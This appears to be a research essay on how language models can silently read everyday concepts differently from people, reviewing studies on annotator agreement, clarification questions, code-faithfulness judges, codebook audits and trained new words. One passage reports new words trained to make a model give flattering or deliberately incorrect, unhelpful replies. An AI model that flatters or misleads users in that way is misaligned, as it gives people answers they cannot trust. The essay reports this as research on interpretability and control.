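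Clearer instructions can increase agreement. Nakamura and colleagues rewrote the codebook for a category about an adversary's domestic politics, adding rules for mixed cases. Agreement among the three people rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. Most of the newer models also agreed more closely with the three people, but Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B did worse with the longer instructions. Much of the original disagreement therefore came from the codebook. But 0.64 is still well below near-perfect agreement, and Nakamura and colleagues think some texts will remain ambiguous under any usable codebook. Halterman and Keith leave truly ambiguous tasks out of their analysis.

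A teacher's objects therefore fall into three sets: fragile, not fragile and undecided. A model can make mistakes only about the first two. If it labels an undecided object without marking it as undecided, its label takes the place of a decision the teacher hasn't made, and the teacher may later disagree with it.

### Whether people's differences are more familiar

Defenders of a stricter standard for models can reply that human misunderstandings are few and structured, as Mancoridis and colleagues assume, so teachers know what to look for. The experiment with finches supports only the claim about structure. People fell into groups and gave stable answers, so their differences had some structure.

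But people were mostly unaware of those differences. They typically guessed that about two thirds of people agreed with them, whether the actual share was close to zero or as high as 80%. Their guesses rose reliably only when agreement was above 80%. A teacher may therefore be just as surprised by a human pupil's concept as by a model's, and hidden misgeneralization can occur between two people who both think they agree.

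### One reading in every copy

A mistake in one model can also affect every robot that runs it. Suppose one in ten learners, human or machine, would treat laptops as sturdy. In a warehouse with 100 people, about ten would make this mistake, and their colleagues might correct them. If 100 robots all ran the same model, either all of them would make it or none would.

Let σ² be the variance of one worker's error and ρ the correlation between any two workers' errors. The variance of the average error among n workers is:

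σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ) / n]

Here σ² is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. The expected error rate is 10% in both warehouses, but its standard deviation is 3 percentage points if the workers make mistakes independently (ρ = 0) and 30 points if they all make the same mistakes (ρ = 1). Real people share some mistakes, so the difference would be smaller in practice.

Some models give the same answer almost every time. When Nakamura and colleagues ran Gemma 3 27B ten times with random variation in its output, it gave the same label every time on 98% of the texts that the three people had disagreed about. A research team that used only this model would see almost none of that disagreement. But GPT-OSS-20B changed its label at least once on 41% of such texts.

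Prompting a model to imitate many different people may not fully reproduce the variety in people's concepts. In *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024) used language models to simulate populations of individuals and found that no model reached human levels of conceptual diversity. Models also trained on human or AI preferences generally showed less diversity than versions trained only to follow instructions.

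Using different models may help more. Nakamura and colleagues found that taking a majority vote among models raised agreement with individual people by 0.07 on average, almost as much as the 0.08 gained by comparing models with a majority vote among people. This suggests that different models make partly different mistakes. Copying also has an advantage, because a teacher who finds a mistake in one robot can correct all 100 at once.

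### Differences in size and differences in kind

A model can disagree with a teacher as often as another person does, but on cases where people rarely disagree. Suppose almost everyone agrees on whether 80 of 100 objects are fragile or sturdy, and the other 20 are borderline. A colleague and one model each disagree with the teacher on ten borderline objects. A second model matches the teacher on all 20 borderline objects but classifies ten obviously fragile objects, including a wine glass, as sturdy. All three agree with the teacher on 90% of the objects, even though almost no person would make the second model's mistakes.

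The results for clear political texts show little sign of such a difference, but harder cases might reveal one. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) reports one for image classifiers. The researchers generated 1,008 images on which pairs of classifiers confidently chose different categories, then asked 60 people to choose between the same two categories. Seventeen other classifiers matched an individual person's choice 67.3% of the time, while two people matched each other 81.3% of the time.

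The four classifiers used to create the images scored close to 50% on images made with them. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because on each image two of them disagreed, so exactly one of those two could match a person's answer. The scores of the other 17 classifiers don't have this problem. None of the classifiers were language models, but a similar experiment with words could reveal differences that random examples miss.

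*Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (Spangher, Ho et al., 2026) provides more direct evidence on language models. In the experiment, one model labels texts according to a concept, and another sees the labelled texts and writes instructions that could have produced the labels. The first model then follows those instructions on new texts, and the researchers check whether these labels match its original ones. For 65 of 1,270 concepts, performance levelled off below the threshold as models became more capable. Many of these concepts concerned identity or social groups. GPT-5.6, far more capable than the models in the main experiment, also stayed below the threshold on all 65.

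The researchers found earlier studies of human agreement for 37 of these concepts, and people agreed moderately or highly on 76% of them. For example, trained annotators largely agreed on whom a dark-humour meme was mocking. This suggests that people and models differ in kind, but the people labelled examples, while the models had to work out a rule from labels and put it into words, which people might also find difficult.

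A decisive experiment would give people and current models the same explanation of an everyday word such as "fragile" and ask them to label the same objects twice. Some objects would be random, some borderline, and some chosen because a trained robot tends to select them. Two comparisons would then separate size from kind:

- For size, researchers would subtract the average disagreement between two people from the average disagreement between a person and a model, and use the repeated labels to allow for inconsistency.
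- For kind, they would count how often a model rejects a label that everyone else in the human group shares, and compare this with how often a person left out of the group does so. They could also sort people into groups, as Marti and colleagues did, and check whether the model fits any group as well as a new person would.

A model could pass both tests on the random objects but fail them on the objects the robot selects. None of these studies tests language models on objects selected that way.

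## Ways to detect a hidden difference in meaning

A teacher can notice a parse failure without any effort. If another check can find differences in meaning with almost as little effort, it matters less that language models seldom fail in an obvious way. Training diagnostics can't serve as that check for a word like "tidy", because they need a separate measure of success.

### Asking the teacher

The simplest check is for the model to ask the person questions. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 interviewed people for five minutes about which articles they would read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, or which email addresses a website should accept. Depending on the group, GPT-4 asked open questions, asked yes-or-no questions, or invented borderline cases for the person to judge. It then predicted the person's answers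 on new cases. In comparison groups, people instead wrote a paragraph about their preferences or labelled existing examples. In all, 388 people took part.

The interviews led to better predictions than the written paragraphs in 6 of 10 comparisons. Yes-or-no questions did better on every topic, although the difference on the moral topic could be due to chance. People generally found the interviews no more demanding than writing.

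On the email task, GPT-4's predictions were slightly worse with the paragraph a participant had written than with no information about the participant. One participant wrote that an address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", then accepted one ending in ".edu". A teacher's own definition can therefore be a poor guide to which cases the teacher would accept, and asking about a particular case can reveal this.

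"Is a laptop fragile?" would take a teacher two seconds to answer, but the model has to ask it. Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, gave GPT-3.5 the earlier part of real conversations and had it write the expert's next message. The table shows how often the message asked for clarification:

| Conversations | Human experts | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
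| Emotional support | 3.05% | 0% |
| English lessons | 3.77% | 0.57% |
| Persuading someone to donate | 0.28% | 0% |

A low rate of clarification isn't always a fault. *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) reports that AI assistants asked for or offered clarification in 2% of their turns in real chats, compared with 6% for their users. But people playing the role of an assistant in another dataset also did so in only 2% of turns.

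The same researchers tested whether models ask questions when they need to. They built a benchmark of 1,740 real requests, using a program that predicted from each request whether the user would later have to correct, clarify or extend the conversation. When the benchmark called for a question, seven models asked a suitable one only 2.22% of the time. This figure probably exaggerates the problem, because some of these requests, such as "What causes tailbone pain?", seem reasonable to answer directly. The models could evidently ask when told to. When the program predicted a need for a question, adding an instruction to ask one raised the overall score of Llama 3.1 8B to 54%, while the models without this help averaged 23%.

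More recent models don't always ask well either. In *LHAW* (2026), a study of long tasks with missing details, an AI judge classified GPT-5.2 as asking for more than it needed in 38% of the trials in which it asked anything, and Gemini models as asking for too little in 31%. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) reports that models prompted to clarify either did so on every query or asked questions too vague to help. In software tasks, *Asking What Matters* (2026) found that performance often levelled off or fell as models asked more questions.

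Training can help a model decide when to ask. The agent in *CLEAT* (2026) asked about 85.6% of vague instructions and was right about whether to ask 84% of the time. But "vague" here means that the instruction leaves out a detail, such as a date or a file format. "Don't stack anything on fragile objects" leaves out nothing obvious, so a model that applies "fragile" only to glass and ceramic may not recognize a need to ask. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) also argues that models rarely ask about ambiguity even when they recognize it.

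### Comparing several readings

An engineer can look for ambiguity without relying on the model to notice it. The model turns one explanation into several tests, and the teacher judges the cases where the tests give different results. *CLAIM* (2026) builds on a similar idea, that different models tend to give similar answers to a well-specified request and different answers to an ambiguous one.

Suppose the data lists the material and thickness of each object, and the model writes three tests for "fragile":

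- Test A looks for glass or ceramic.
- Test B looks for anything less than 3 mm thick.
- Test C requires both.

The table shows which objects each test and the teacher would call fragile:

| Object | Material and thickness | Test A | Test B | Test C | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine glass | Glass, 1 mm | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chopping board | Glass, 8 mm | Yes | No | No | No |
| Egg | Eggshell, 0.4 mm | No | Yes | No | Yes |
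| Mixing bowl | Steel, 1 mm | No | Yes | No | No |
| Laptop | Aluminium, 15 mm | No | No | No | Yes |
| Frying pan | Iron, 5 mm | No | No | No | No |

The tests give different results for the chopping board, the egg and the mixing bowl, so the teacher answers three questions instead of six. The answers rule out all three tests, because A is wrong about the board and the egg, B about the bowl, and C about the egg. The model might then write a fourth test, which counts an object as fragile if it is less than 3 mm thick and not made of metal. This test matches all three answers and is also right about the wine glass and the frying pan.

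The new test still classifies the laptop as sturdy. The original tests all misclassified it in the same way, so nobody asked the teacher about it. In general, if L₁ to Lₖ are the sets of objects that the k tests pick out, the teacher sees only objects that belong to some of these sets but not all of them, and so never sees an error that every test makes.

Tests from the same source are likely to share errors. If three tests each had an independent 50% chance of missing laptops, there would be a 12.5% chance that all three missed them. If they all miss laptops for the same reason, such as a table with no column for electronics, the chance stays at 50% however many tests the model writes. Using several models should help, since the experiment with political texts suggested that different models make partly different mistakes. The teacher could also judge a few objects on which the tests agree,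 preferably ones the robot tends to stack things on.

It isn't clear how much teachers would gain from seeing the disputed cases first. Li and colleagues suggested disagreement sampling for future interviews but did not try it. In a small exploratory experiment with simulated users, they compared examples chosen at random with examples chosen for uncertainty or for variety, and found no significant difference.

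A teacher's behaviour can expose an error that all the tests share. *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes ALGAE, a method that starts from demonstrations. A language model proposes features that might explain what the teacher did, inverse reinforcement learning estimates how much each feature matters, and the two steps alternate. If a teacher kept avoiding laptops, material and thickness would explain this poorly, and the language model might propose "contains electronics" as a feature.

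This could ease the problem with the earlier experiments on notches, where researchers had to write the candidate explanations by hand. Peng and colleagues report that ALGAE learned rewards that generalized from a few demonstrations, in simulation and on real robots. It would still need a demonstration with a laptop and a way to compute the new feature from the robot's data.

### Telling faithful code from code that only runs

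A program could also check generated code against the explanation before anyone uses it. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) try this in *SemOPT* for *optimization modelling*, where a language model turns a written problem into code for a solver. The solver is a program that finds the best plan within given limits. Suppose a bakery wants the cheapest way to bake at least 40 loaves. If the code requires at most 40 instead, it will run without an error and the solver will return a plan to bake none.

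The researchers call this a *semantic error*, as opposed to a *syntactic error*, which makes the code crash or leaves the solver with no possible plan. When a language model reviewed its own failed attempts for three rounds, it corrected 66.7% of the syntactic errors but only 21.4% of the semantic ones. It had an error message to work from only for the syntactic errors.

SemOPT therefore trains a separate judge, based on the small model Qwen3-4B, to score how faithfully code represents a problem. The training problems have known best values, such as the lowest possible cost. Code that runs and returns the known value counts as faithful, and code that runs but returns another value counts as unfaithful. The researchers also planted errors in correct code to create more difficult examples. For a problem P, training minimizes:

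−log σ(R(P, C₁) − R(P, C₂))

Here C₁ is faithful code, C₂ is unfaithful code, R is the judge's score, and σ converts the difference between the scores into a probability. The loss is small when the faithful code scores much higher.

SemOPT accepts code that scores above a threshold. Otherwise, it searches for an alternative by reconsidering the overall strategy, the equations and the code. The table shows how well the judge separates the two kinds of code. The figures are the probability that a random faithful program scores higher than a random unfaithful one, so guessing would give 0.5:

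| Problem set | Qwen3-4B before training | GPT-4.1 Nano | Trained judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| NL4Opt | 0.546 | 0.596 | 0.744 |
| ComplexLP | 0.619 | 0.701 | 0.820 |
| ComplexOR | 0.576 | 0.611 | 0.833 |

This is much more informative than knowing that code runs, or than the stated confidence of models that had the wrong definition of "toxic". But the judge would still rank about one pair in five incorrectly.

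The paper's abstract reports that SemOPT beat the best competing method by an average of 7.6 percentage points on three complex problem sets. For that figure, a problem counts as solved if any of several attempts is right, but a user without the answer key couldn't tell which one. When the judge has to choose the attempt, the average improvement is about 3.7 points. SemOPT still solved about twice as many ComplexLP problems as a plain prompt to the same language model (82.9% compared with 41.4%).

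The method can miss wrong code that returns the right value. If a bakery's cheapest plan uses only one oven, code that omits a second oven may return the same cost as correct code. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this problem, so they also compared the formulations themselves on 100 problems, partly by human audit. SemOPT still did better than its strongest trained competitor.

Everyday concepts don't come with known answers, so the teacher would have to label examples to train the judge. The judge also compares code only with the written explanation. It can catch code that turns "at least" into "at most", but if the teacher writes "fragile" without mentioning laptops, code that leaves out laptops may look faithful.

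### Finding out why labels disagree

When a model and a person label a text differently, an accuracy score records an error but not its cause. Tai and Li (2026), in *When F1 Is Not Enough*, propose an audit to find the cause. It starts with the categories that have unusually low scores, or that the model applies much too often or too rarely, and checks which other categories the model confuses them with. A researcher then reads five to ten of the affected texts and chooses among four explanations:

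- The codebook is clear, and the model failed to follow it.
- The human label is wrong, or people labelled similar texts inconsistently.
- The codebook is unclear or contradicts itself, but rewording can fix it.
- The codebook doesn't settle the question, and someone has to decide what the category should cover.

Only a rewording problem leads to a revision, which the researcher then tests on new texts.

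Tai and Li tried this with Llama-3.3-70B on the Pakistani codebook. The model labeled 30% of the reports that belonged under "other" as "assassination". The codebook's definition of an assassination required deliberate targeting, but a clarification said that the label applied when someone found a body with bullet wounds. After Tai and Li added the targeting condition to the clarification and wrote clearer rules for "other", the F1 score for "other" rose from 0.429 to 0.535 on 1,045 new reports.

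The model also missed many government attacks on civilians, but here people had given different labels to nearly identical reports of security forces destroying suspected militants' houses. Tai and Li did not revise this codebook entry, since revising it would have meant fitting it to inconsistent labels.

The other codebook concerns how politicians claim credit for the results of European summits. Its original coders reached agreement of 0.78 (Krippendorff's alpha) after several rounds of training, but independent coders who had only the published codebook reached about 0.43. The text apparently left out some of what the categories meant. One rule treated statements that Europe "must" or "should" act as purely descriptive, while another allowed such statements to assign credit. Clarifying these rules raised the F1 score for shared credit from 0.589 to 0.653.

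A clarification written for one model can mislead another. Tai and Li wrote a further revision based on Gemma 4 31B's errors. It raised Gemma's score for shared credit by 0.044 but lowered Llama's by 0.029. These are small changes on 321 texts, but they suggest that a teacher should repeat the audit after switching models.

The audit doesn't need many labelled texts. In repeated samples of only 20 per category, it identified the same main problems at least 96% of the time. But it starts from disagreements between the model and the human labels, so it can't find a mistake they share, as in the earlier example of a protest codebook that never mentioned violence. Tai and Li also caution that a higher score shows only that the new wording helps a model reproduce the existing labels, and that experts still have to decide whether the rule is right.

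### New words for human and machine concepts

The methods so far keep the teacher's word and look for differences in how the model applies it. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, suggest inventing new words instead. They assume that people and machines have different concepts, even for familiar words such as "sentiment". People are more likely to assume that the machine's concept matches their own when the word is familiar, so a new word could prompt them to check.

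To teach a model a new word, the researchers add it to the model's vocabulary with its own embedding, the list of numbers that represents it. They collect prompts that contain the word, each with a preferred reply and a rejected one. Training then changes only the new embedding, E_w, to minimize the average loss:

min over E_w of the average of L(x, y_c, y_r)

Here x is the prompt, y_c is the preferred reply and y_r is the rejected one. The loss L falls as the model learns to favour the preferred reply. The rest of the model stays the same, so the model behaves exactly as before when nobody uses the word.

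In one experiment, researchers asked a Gemma model for replies of 400 to 600 or 600 to 1,000 words, and none of its replies fell within the requested range. Many more did when the researchers replaced "ensure" in the request with a new word trained on replies of the right length.

Another experiment tested how varied Gemma's replies were by having it repeatedly guess a number from 1 to 9. Random guessing finds the number within ten tries 69% of the time, since 1 − (8/9)¹⁰ = 0.69. Gemma nearly always guessed 5 or 7, so even 100 tries gave it only about a 20% chance of finding it. A new word trained to produce varied replies made success much more likely.

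These experiments show that a new word can give people better control over a model, but they don't test whether the model's concepts differ from people's. Gemma may have had an ordinary concept of 600 words and still tended to write less. Hewitt and colleagues assume that the concepts differ and expect the difference to grow as machines surpass people, though they discuss the objection that larger models will close the gap.

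A follow-up gives more direct evidence of differences. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) trained new words in Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small model, for seven kinds of reply, including short, flattering and incorrect ones. On average, the words closed 92% of the gap between the model's usual replies and the training examples. The researchers then asked the model what each word meant, replaced the word in the prompt with the model's answer, and measured the effect. This *plug-in evaluation*, like the operational thesaurus, tests a phrase by its effect on the output.

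Gemma was trained to associate a word with single-sentence replies, and one of the synonyms it gave for that word was "lack". Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" cut its replies from an average of 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The phrase also shortened the median reply of a different model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call "lack" a *machine-only synonym* because it means "brief" to these models but not to people. The claim about people rests on the researchers' intuition, and someone who received such an odd request might also write less. Most synonyms had weaker effects, and the first one Gemma gave closed 25% of the gap on average.

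Longer descriptions did much better, closing 83% of the gap. But a description can work even if a person couldn't learn the word's meaning from it. For the word trained on incorrect answers, the description included instructions to sound "overtly enthusiastic and slightly confused" or to be unhelpful and brief, and a suggestion to use random strings of characters. The resulting replies scored as even more incorrect than the training examples. A random string is a wrong answer, but it wouldn't help a teacher who wanted plausible mistakes for a quiz.

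Each of the seven new words also required 2,100 training replies, although the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro did quite well with just ten examples in its prompt. A teacher could likewise create a new word for their own concept of fragility by supplying examples of what it covers. If none of the examples involved a laptop, the model would again have to guess whether the word applied to one.
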